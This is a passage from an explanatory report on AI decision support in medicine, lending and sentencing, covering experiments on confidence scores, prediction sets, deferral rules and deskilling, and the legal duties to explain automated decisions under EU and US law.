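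The score helps people catch mistakes only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. In the earlier invented example, the model gave 50 patients with lung scars a 90% chance of pneumonia, and 25 of them did not have it. A doctor who trusted the score would check those patients less carefully than without it.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Beyond Predictions*, the original report of the 272-participant experiment that Wang later described for physicians. Online participants used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases. Participants learned the right answer after every decision, which is the kind of feedback Berger and colleagues think people need to benefit from explanations.

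| What participants saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Answer and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Answer and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The researchers chose the AI's eight mistakes so that four had misleadingly high confidence scores and four had suitably low ones. Showing the score multiplied the odds that participants would follow a high-confidence mistake by about 2.8. If 70% of people would follow such a mistake without the score, about 87% would follow it with the score. Showing the score reduced the odds of following a low-confidence mistake by about 40%.

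Across all eight mistakes, the score had no detectable effect on overreliance. Participants did better mainly because they followed more of the right advice. In a hospital, the effect on overreliance would depend on how many of the model's mistakes were made with high confidence. Few of the model's mistakes were high-confidence in Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews.

### Performance on similar past cases

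A record of how the AI did on similar cases could expose overconfidence, because it comes from outcomes rather than the model's own calculation. Behzad and colleagues built such a record by training a decision tree to predict where the AI would make mistakes. Each end branch of the tree grouped similar people, and the screen showed the AI's accuracy for that group, such as 82.5%, beside its overall accuracy of 80%.

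This record worked about as well as the confidence score, and chance could explain the differences between them. It reduced the odds of following a low-confidence mistake by about 45%, but like the confidence score, it also raised the odds of following a high-confidence one, in its case by a factor of about 1.9.

Wang describes the record as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident", but the original figures show that participants who saw the record followed confident mistakes more often than those who saw only the AI's answer.

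The experiment could not have shown the record's main advantage. The researchers selected cases in which the confidence score and the record were both above or both below 80%, so whenever the AI was confidently wrong, its record was also above 80%. A hospital would want the record for cases where it differs from the confidence score, such as the patients with lung scars.

The gains are also uncertain. Participants who saw the confidence score or the record did significantly better than those without AI, but the researchers recruited the group without AI separately instead of assigning people to it at random. With these signals, participants made about one more right decision in 40 than with the AI's answer alone.

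Telling participants the AI's overall accuracy made them follow its advice more, but it gave them no way to tell which answers to doubt. They were only 0.6 percentage points more accurate than with the AI's answer alone.

A local record needs many past cases with known outcomes, which a lender or court may not have. It also depends on how well someone can group the cases, and the tree that predicted the AI's mistakes was right only 66% of the time.

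### Splitting the advice by source

Some systems combine several kinds of data, such as an X-ray and a patient's notes, into one recommendation. If the software showed a separate answer for each kind of data, the doctor might notice when the answers conflict and look more closely.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this idea in the same experiment that found a small benefit from written explanations. The 240 online participants, all in Germany or Austria, judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Half the participants saw only the combined assessment, and the others saw all three.

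| | Combined answer only | All three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Wrong advice overridden when photographs and specifications agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Wrong advice overridden when they disagreed | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Splitting the advice made participants worse at catching mistakes. Their overall accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points because most of the advice they now followed was right, but chance could explain that gain. By these figures, split advice would improve accuracy if the AI was right more than about 55% of the time, and would reduce it otherwise.

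The loss came entirely from cases where the photographs and specifications led to the same answer. Participants apparently took the agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake with both kinds of data.

Disagreement had no effect on participants' decisions. In a working system, disagreement might well be a sign of error, and people might learn to use it if, unlike these participants, they found out the right answers. The researchers suggest showing the separate answers only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict means for the system's reliability. Experiments would have to test whether either change helps.

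Whichever version they saw, participants were right between 61.8% and 66.9% of the time. They would have done better by accepting every answer.

### Passing cases to a person

Software can also decide the clearer cases and pass the rest to a doctor, who then has more time for each. In-Mind describes a more elaborate version that accounts for which kinds of case a particular doctor handles well.

When the software decides a case without referring it to a doctor, nobody reviews the answer, so the software is no longer decision support. These unreviewed cases include the mistakes it makes with high confidence. In the invented example, every patient's rating was either 90% or 10%, so a rule that referred patients with ratings between 20% and 80% to the doctor would have referred no one. The hospital could refer every patient with lung scars, but only if it already knew that the model performed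 badly on them.

### Lists of possible answers

Another way to share the work is to let the software narrow the options and the doctor choose among them. The software can do this with a prediction set, which lists every answer it cannot rule out at a chosen level of confidence. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a set containing diseases B and D at the 95% level.

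To build such sets, developers take past cases with known diagnoses and score how well each true diagnosis fitted the model's output. They then choose a cut-off that 95% of the true diagnoses pass. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis that passes the cut-off. If new patients resemble the past ones, the list will include the right diagnosis about 95% of the time. Raising the level to 99% makes the lists longer. Like overall accuracy, the 95% is an average, so the lists may include the right diagnosis much less often for a group such as patients with lung scars.

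How much a list helps depends on who uses it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is on the list, and a guesser who picks from it at random. If every list had two diagnoses and included the right one 95% of the time, the expert would be right 95% of the time and the guesser 47.5%.

Some versions only let people choose an answer from the list. This prevents some mistakes, but it forces a doctor to be wrong whenever the list omits the correct diagnosis, even if they would have recognised it. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) cites Straitouri and colleagues on this trade-off, and Cresswell and colleagues, who found that prediction sets improved people's performance.

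A list can also look more complete than it is. GPT-4's lists of five diagnoses may have looked that way to the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study. Unlike prediction sets, those lists had no guaranteed level of confidence, but a doctor in a hurry might also assume that a prediction set is complete.

### Calling in a second person

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) evaluates a rule under which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. The first person never sees the AI's answer, so they cannot rely on it too much.

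Take the earlier example of an AI that is right about 80% of patients and a doctor who is right about 75%, with independent mistakes, and add a second doctor like the first. For 100 patients, the rule gives these results:

| | Patients | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor and AI both right | 60 | 60 |
| First doctor and AI both wrong | 5 | 0 |
| First doctor and AI disagree, so a second doctor decides | 35 | 26 |
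| All | 100 | 86 |

The rule is right about 86% of the time, compared with 81% when the doctor in that example saw the AI's advice.

A hospital could instead have two doctors judge every case and call in a third when they disagreed. This would be right about 84% of the time and need about 238 judgements per 100 patients, compared with 135 for the rule with the AI. *The hybrid confirmation tree* reports results on six existing datasets, which covered medical diagnosis, deepfakes, political forecasts and rearrest. On these, the rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

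The assumption of independent mistakes matters a great deal. Suppose the first doctor and the AI were both wrong about 15 patients instead of five, with the same accuracy as before. They would then disagree about only 15 patients. Even a second doctor who was always right could raise overall accuracy to no more than 85%, because nobody would recheck the 15 patients for whom the first doctor and the AI had agreed on the wrong answer.

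Disputed cases are also likely to be difficult, so the second doctor may be less accurate on them than usual. In the original example, the rule beats the AI alone only if the second doctor is right about more than 57% of the disputed cases.

A hospital can choose whom to consult as well as when. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) used prediction sets to select which of several people's answers to combine for each case. This worked better than simpler ways of selecting people, but the test was a simulation using labels people had already given to images.

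### Online participants and professionals

Most of the direct evidence for these designs comes from people without professional training in the task. Buçinca and colleagues used a task about meals because judges and clinicians are difficult and expensive to recruit. The used-car experiment excluded professional dealers and appraisers. Wang's recommendations for physicians are based on members of the public guessing incomes. The evidence for the tie-breaking rule comes from formulas and stored judgements, not from people using the rule.

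Experiments with clinicians offer some indirect support for having people decide before they see the AI's advice. In Xu and colleagues' study, physicians deferred more to wrong advice when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis. Professionals may also gain more from deciding first, because their initial answers are more likely to be right. But they may be more attached to those answers, like the professors in the study of ear images who rejected correct advice.

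The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments largely trusted an AI's labels even when patients' recoveries contradicted them, so there is less reason to expect doctors to make good use of a local record.

Some hospitals already use these designs, including the English ones where staff read chest X-rays before seeing the AI's output. So deciding first is practical, but its use in hospitals does not show how many mistakes it prevents. Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning doctors to see the advice before or after reading the X-ray themselves, then counting how often they follow wrong advice.

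### Tiredness and time pressure

A design that works in a 15-minute experiment may fail at the end of a long shift. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) followed the SHAKED system in a busy emergency department for four weeks. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but the share of doctors using the system fell from 68% to 30%.

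Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the system by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 29% chance four hours later. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but a growing queue of patients could have the same effect. The fall in use over the four weeks might also reflect fading novelty.

The study measured doctors' use of the system. A doctor who never opens it cannot overrely on it but also gets no benefit. This is a particular problem for designs that show advice only on request, such as one that Buçinca and colleagues tested. When advice appears automatically, tired doctors may instead save effort by accepting it, but the study did not test whether they accepted more wrong advice.

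Doctors were more likely to use SHAKED for radiology consultations, which suggests they still thought it worth the effort for some decisions. A hospital might therefore do better to ask doctors for a separate first judgement only in selected cases, instead of interrupting them for every patient.

### Loss of skill

Deciding first and calling in a second doctor both depend on doctors being able to judge cases without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors lose that ability after using AI. Four Polish centres began using AI in late 2021 to help find polyps (growths in the bowel). The software was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it.

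In those unassisted colonoscopies, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% during the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study was not randomised, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, although the result held after adjustment for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload could be responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible cause. The number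 of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

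| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors did better with AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results without AI had changed significantly from the start of the trial. Given the uncertainty, the experienced doctors' results without AI could still have fallen by about five percentage points. Three of the less experienced doctors also performed no more than 25 colonoscopies each in the final phase.

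The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors did their final colonoscopies when AI was no longer available. According to Scientific American, the Polish researchers think continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused". If the problem is reduced attention rather than lost knowledge, doctors might become more careful again once they stop expecting help.

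Trainees face a different risk, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "never-skilling". They may fail to develop an ability because AI does the work through which they would normally learn it. But in Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues' *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so individual differences in ability could easily explain the result.

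Even a moderate loss of skill would make the tie-breaking rule less useful. If both doctors' accuracy fell from 75% to 69%, the rule's accuracy would fall from 86% to 82%, only slightly above the AI's 80%. Deciding first might help prevent such a loss, because doctors would keep making their own diagnoses. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that researchers study cognitive forcing for this purpose.

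## What the law requires to be explained, and to whom

A doctor who sees an AI rating needs to know whether to act on it. A person refused a loan needs to know why, whether the lender had the facts right, and what would change the decision. Some laws therefore specify what the makers of an AI system must tell the professionals who use it, and others give rights to the person the decision is about.

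### What the AI Act requires for users

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, though many of its rules start later. It sets demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness and AI in many medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider, and the hospital or bank that uses it the deployer.

Under Article 13, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. If the maker of a pneumonia model knew that it did badly on patients with lung scars, it would have to tell hospitals. The requirement to describe features that help explain an output holds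 only "where applicable", so a provider could comply without supplying a heatmap or any other post-hoc explanation.

Article 14 requires human oversight. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output and override it. The wording Mishcon de Reya reproduces also requires providers to enable these people to "remain aware" of automation bias.

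Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because a doctor can understand the bias and still not know which of today's ratings is wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a bank that gives its loan officers two minutes per application encourages them to accept the score, regardless of the instructions in the provider's manual.

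Technical standards could specify how to test for overreliance, but they are late. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management, according to the European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The missing standards are one reason the EU postponed these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies Articles 13 and 14 from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 and never redesigns it could keep it outside the rules indefinitely.

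### When American clinical software counts as a medical device

In the United States, an explanation can help determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a piece of clinical software at all. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision support from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January 2026, sets out how the agency interprets the four conditions. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must:

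1. not process or analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces;
2. display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines;
3. support or make recommendations to a health professional, without replacing the professional's judgement; and
4. enable the professional to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

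Software that analyzes chest X-rays fails the first condition, so it is a device however well its output is explained. A program that recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic use could be exempt from regulation if it met the fourth condition.

To meet that condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of which patients the software is for, what inputs it needs, how its developers built it and what data they used. It also recommends giving doctors the validation results, including any groups for which performance is untested or highly variable, and a warning when a particular patient's data are missing or unusual. The recommendations apply to complex and proprietary software too, though companies may meet the condition in other ways. Much of this information concerns the software's past performance rather than how it reaches a result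 for a single patient.

The FDA also says automation bias gets worse when doctors have to act urgently and lack time to consider other information, so under the guidance, software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth condition. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test may escape active regulation, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours does not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA previously applied this limit under the third condition, so the practical effect is the same, and that the agency still has not defined "time-critical".

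The law exempts some software from the FDA's checks on safety and effectiveness partly because doctors are supposed to check its recommendations themselves. The software must be intended to let them review the basis for a recommendation, and the FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can do so. The weakness is that software can qualify without evidence that busy doctors actually do this review. Even physicians trained to use AI did much worse in a trial when its recommendations were flawed.

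### European rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from some decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In most cases they can also give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

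A lender might try to avoid these duties by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. But an applicant's claim to an explanation under this rule weakens as the loan officer relies more on their own judgment, and the applicant may still have no such right if the score is only one consideration among many.

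Article 86 of the AI Act should help to fill this gap, because it also covers decisions that people make on the basis of AI output. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC, a European consumer federation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not specify how much detail that requires.

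The right is also limited to the uses listed in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A patient whose doctor used an AI rating from a medical device would generally have to rely on other law, such as the rules on informed consent.

In practice, applicants probably cannot use the right in Article 86 before December 2027, because it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the 2026 amendment postponed those rules. The amendment did not expressly postpone Article 86 itself, which belongs to a part of the Act that has applied since 2 August 2026.

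### A telephone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on the GDPR's right to an explanation began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, the company told her that it had given socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment.

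An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough. CK went back to court. An expert appointed by that court thought she should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which people got the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

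In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of how an automated decision-making process worked and of its result. The main purpose is to let them express their view and contest the decision. The company must therefore describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how.

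A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough by itself, because most people could not understand either. A company also cannot refuse to give an explanation because its system is too complicated. The judges suggested that, in a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

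The words "actually applied" appear to require an explanation to be faithful to the real calculation. An account of equal weighting that does not match that calculation would fail, however reasonable it sounded. A rough approximation of a black-box model might fail for the same reason, though the judges did not discuss particular explanation methods.

A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. This is a sensible compromise, because a court's expert can run a secret model and check an explanation without publishing the formula. But the process was slow. CK, whose dispute was over a phone contract, got this answer more than five years after the first court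 decision.

### American notices of refusal

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles an applicant to the specific principal reasons. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

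The lender must give its real reasons, even if the applicant would struggle to see how they relate to repaying a loan. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can cite "length of residence" without saying whether that length was too short.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies if the lender used a report from a credit bureau. The lender must name the bureau and tell the applicant that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. The applicant can use this second notice to find the underlying facts.

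### One refused loan, explained in different ways

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a simple formula and approves anyone who gets at least 40 points:

score = income + 3 × years of credit history − 2 × card debt − 15 × missed payments

Income and card debt are in thousands of dollars. An applicant earns $40,000, has seven years of credit history and owes $6,000 on credit cards. The lender's file lists one missed payment, which belongs to someone with a similar name. Her score is 40 + 21 − 12 − 15 = 34, so the lender refuses her. Without the mistake, she would have scored 49.

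To find the principal reasons, the lender has to compare the applicant with other applicants. The commentary to Regulation B accepts at least two ways of doing this. The lender can compare her points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
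| Income | 40 | 42 | 58 |
| Credit history | 21 | 14 | 18 |
| Card debt | −12 | −8 | −4 |
| Missed payments | −15 | −6 | −9 |
| Total | 34 | 42 | 63 |

Compared with those who just passed, she loses most on missed payments (9 points), then card debt (4) and income (2). Compared with all applicants, she loses most on income (18), then card debt (8) and missed payments (6). If the lender gave only the top two reasons, she would be alerted to the mistake only under the first comparison, because the second would leave out missed payments. She could object that a factor that changed the decision by itself must be a principal reason, but only if she knew about it.

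A counterfactual might show her that the lender would have approved the loan if her card debt had been $3,000 lower. This is true and gives her a clear target, which the list of reasons does not, but it could also lead her to spend $3,000 making up for someone else's missed payment. The software could equally have given a higher income of $6,000 or the absence of the missed payment as the change that would have led to approval. Only the last would help her contest the decision, and software that looks for changes an applicant can make may leave it out, because nobody can undo a missed payment.

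The full formula would show her every way to reach 40 points. But unless she also saw the data in her file, she would enter zero missed payments, get 49 and not know why the lender had refused her. With a model made of hundreds of decision trees, she could not even calculate a score.

| What she receives | Use in contesting the decision | Use in getting a loan later |
|---|---|---|
| Principal reasons | Good if they include the missed payment | Shows what to work on, but not how much to change |
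| Counterfactual about card debt | None | Gives an exact target, if the lender keeps the same model |
| Formula alone | Little | Shows every route, if she can follow it |
| Her data alone | Reveals the mistake, but not whether it mattered | Little |
| Her data, with a counterfactual for the missed payment | Reveals the mistake and shows that it changed the decision | She may get the loan without changing anything |

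The last row is the most useful and requires no formula. The GDPR comes fairly close to providing it, because the right to see one's data is separate from the right to an explanation, and the two work well together. But the lender still chooses which counterfactuals to report, so a good rule would require a counterfactual for any fact the applicant disputes.

None of these would help her much if she objected to the rule itself. Suppose the formula also penalised certain neighbourhoods, and most people from one ethnic group lived there. From a truthful explanation, she could learn that she lost ten points for her address, but not whether the lender was refusing that group more often than equally reliable applicants from other groups. To find that out, a regulator or court with access to the lender's records would have to compare the results for thousands of applicants.

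### A secret score at sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered Eric Loomis's sentence of six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. He had pleaded guilty to two charges after police linked his car to a drive-by shooting. The report prepared for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge referred to them in court. The company behind COMPAS treated the way it weighed the factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on the basis of accurate information.

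The court rejected his appeal. It reasoned that the scores came from public records and his own answers, so he could check both for mistakes, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the determining factor in a sentence. Reports that contain the scores must include a warning to judges that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority offenders.

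Like an applicant who has her data but no counterfactual, Loomis could have found another man's conviction in his file if it had been there, but he could not have shown how much it raised his score. CK won a stronger right to an explanation in a dispute over a €10 phone contract. The two cases are not strictly comparable, because a judge rather than an algorithm sentenced Loomis, and the GDPR does not govern criminal sentencing even in Europe. But the secrecy around COMPAS is hard to justify when a list of three simple rules predicts rearrest about as well.

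The written warning is also a weak safeguard because it gives a judge reasons to be cautious about every score but does not help the judge identify which ones are wrong. In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, a similarly general statement of the AI's accuracy hardly improved decisions.

### Explanations owed to people

Some of these rules would be justified even if explanations never made a lender or judge more accurate. A loan refusal or a prison sentence changes someone's life, and the institution responsible should be able to give that person its reasons. Giving reasons treats the person as someone who can respond, lets them plan, and limits officials' ability to act on grounds they would be embarrassed to state.

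A lender does not have to give up any accuracy to explain its decisions, because it can give applicants their data and a few true counterfactuals whatever model it uses. There would be a serious objection if the law demanded a model that every applicant could follow. A sceptic could then argue that most applicants would rather have a correct decision than an explained one, and that if lenders had to use less accurate models, they would wrongly refuse more people, to whom they also owe something.

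If people are owed an explanation, it has to be true. A reassuring but false explanation would be worse than none, because it would discourage people from contesting a decision they could have overturned. A study showing that refused applicants can't understand or use their notices would be an argument against this kind of rule, but a study showing that loan officers decide no better with SHAP charts is not.

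Rules meant to prevent errors, by contrast, depend on how professionals behave. Article 14 and the FDA's fourth condition are both based on the assumption that people who receive the right information will use it to catch wrong advice. The small average benefit in Haag's meta-analysis makes that assumption look doubtful when the information is a post-hoc explanation. It may hold better for validation results and warnings about unusual patients, which both sets of rules also call for, but doctors still need time to use them.

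### Whether human oversight protects anyone

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that provide for human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies do harm by making it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems, because a person is supposedly there to catch the mistakes, and by shifting responsibility from those who built and bought the system to the official who makes the final decision. For example, when a wrong score leads to a wrongful detention, the agency can point out that a judge was free to ignore the score.

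Doctors have similar worries about blame. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the tools' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an obvious interest in this outcome, but their argument has some merit, because a doctor who sees one patient at a time cannot discover that a model fails on one group in ten.

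One reply to Green is that human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. The applicant whose file wrongly shows a missed payment needs someone who can listen to her, check the file and reverse the decision. That reviewer is also much better placed to spot mistakes than an official who approves hundreds of scores a day, because the applicant brings information the model never had. Green's evidence is strong against routine approval of AI output but much weaker against a right to have a person reconsider a disputed case.

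Another reply is that providers cannot meet their duties under the AI Act through human oversight alone, because they must also manage risks, use suitable data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. How well this works will depend on enforcement, which cannot begin for these duties before December 2027.

Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and he wants the public to be able to review that evidence. He does not propose letting the software decide alone. Defenders of oversight could accept much of this. A regulator could require a trial in which loan officers or doctors work at their normal pace on cases that include known AI errors, and require the provider to report how many of those errors the participants follow. If they follow nearly all of them, the provider should not be able to count human oversight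 as a safeguard.
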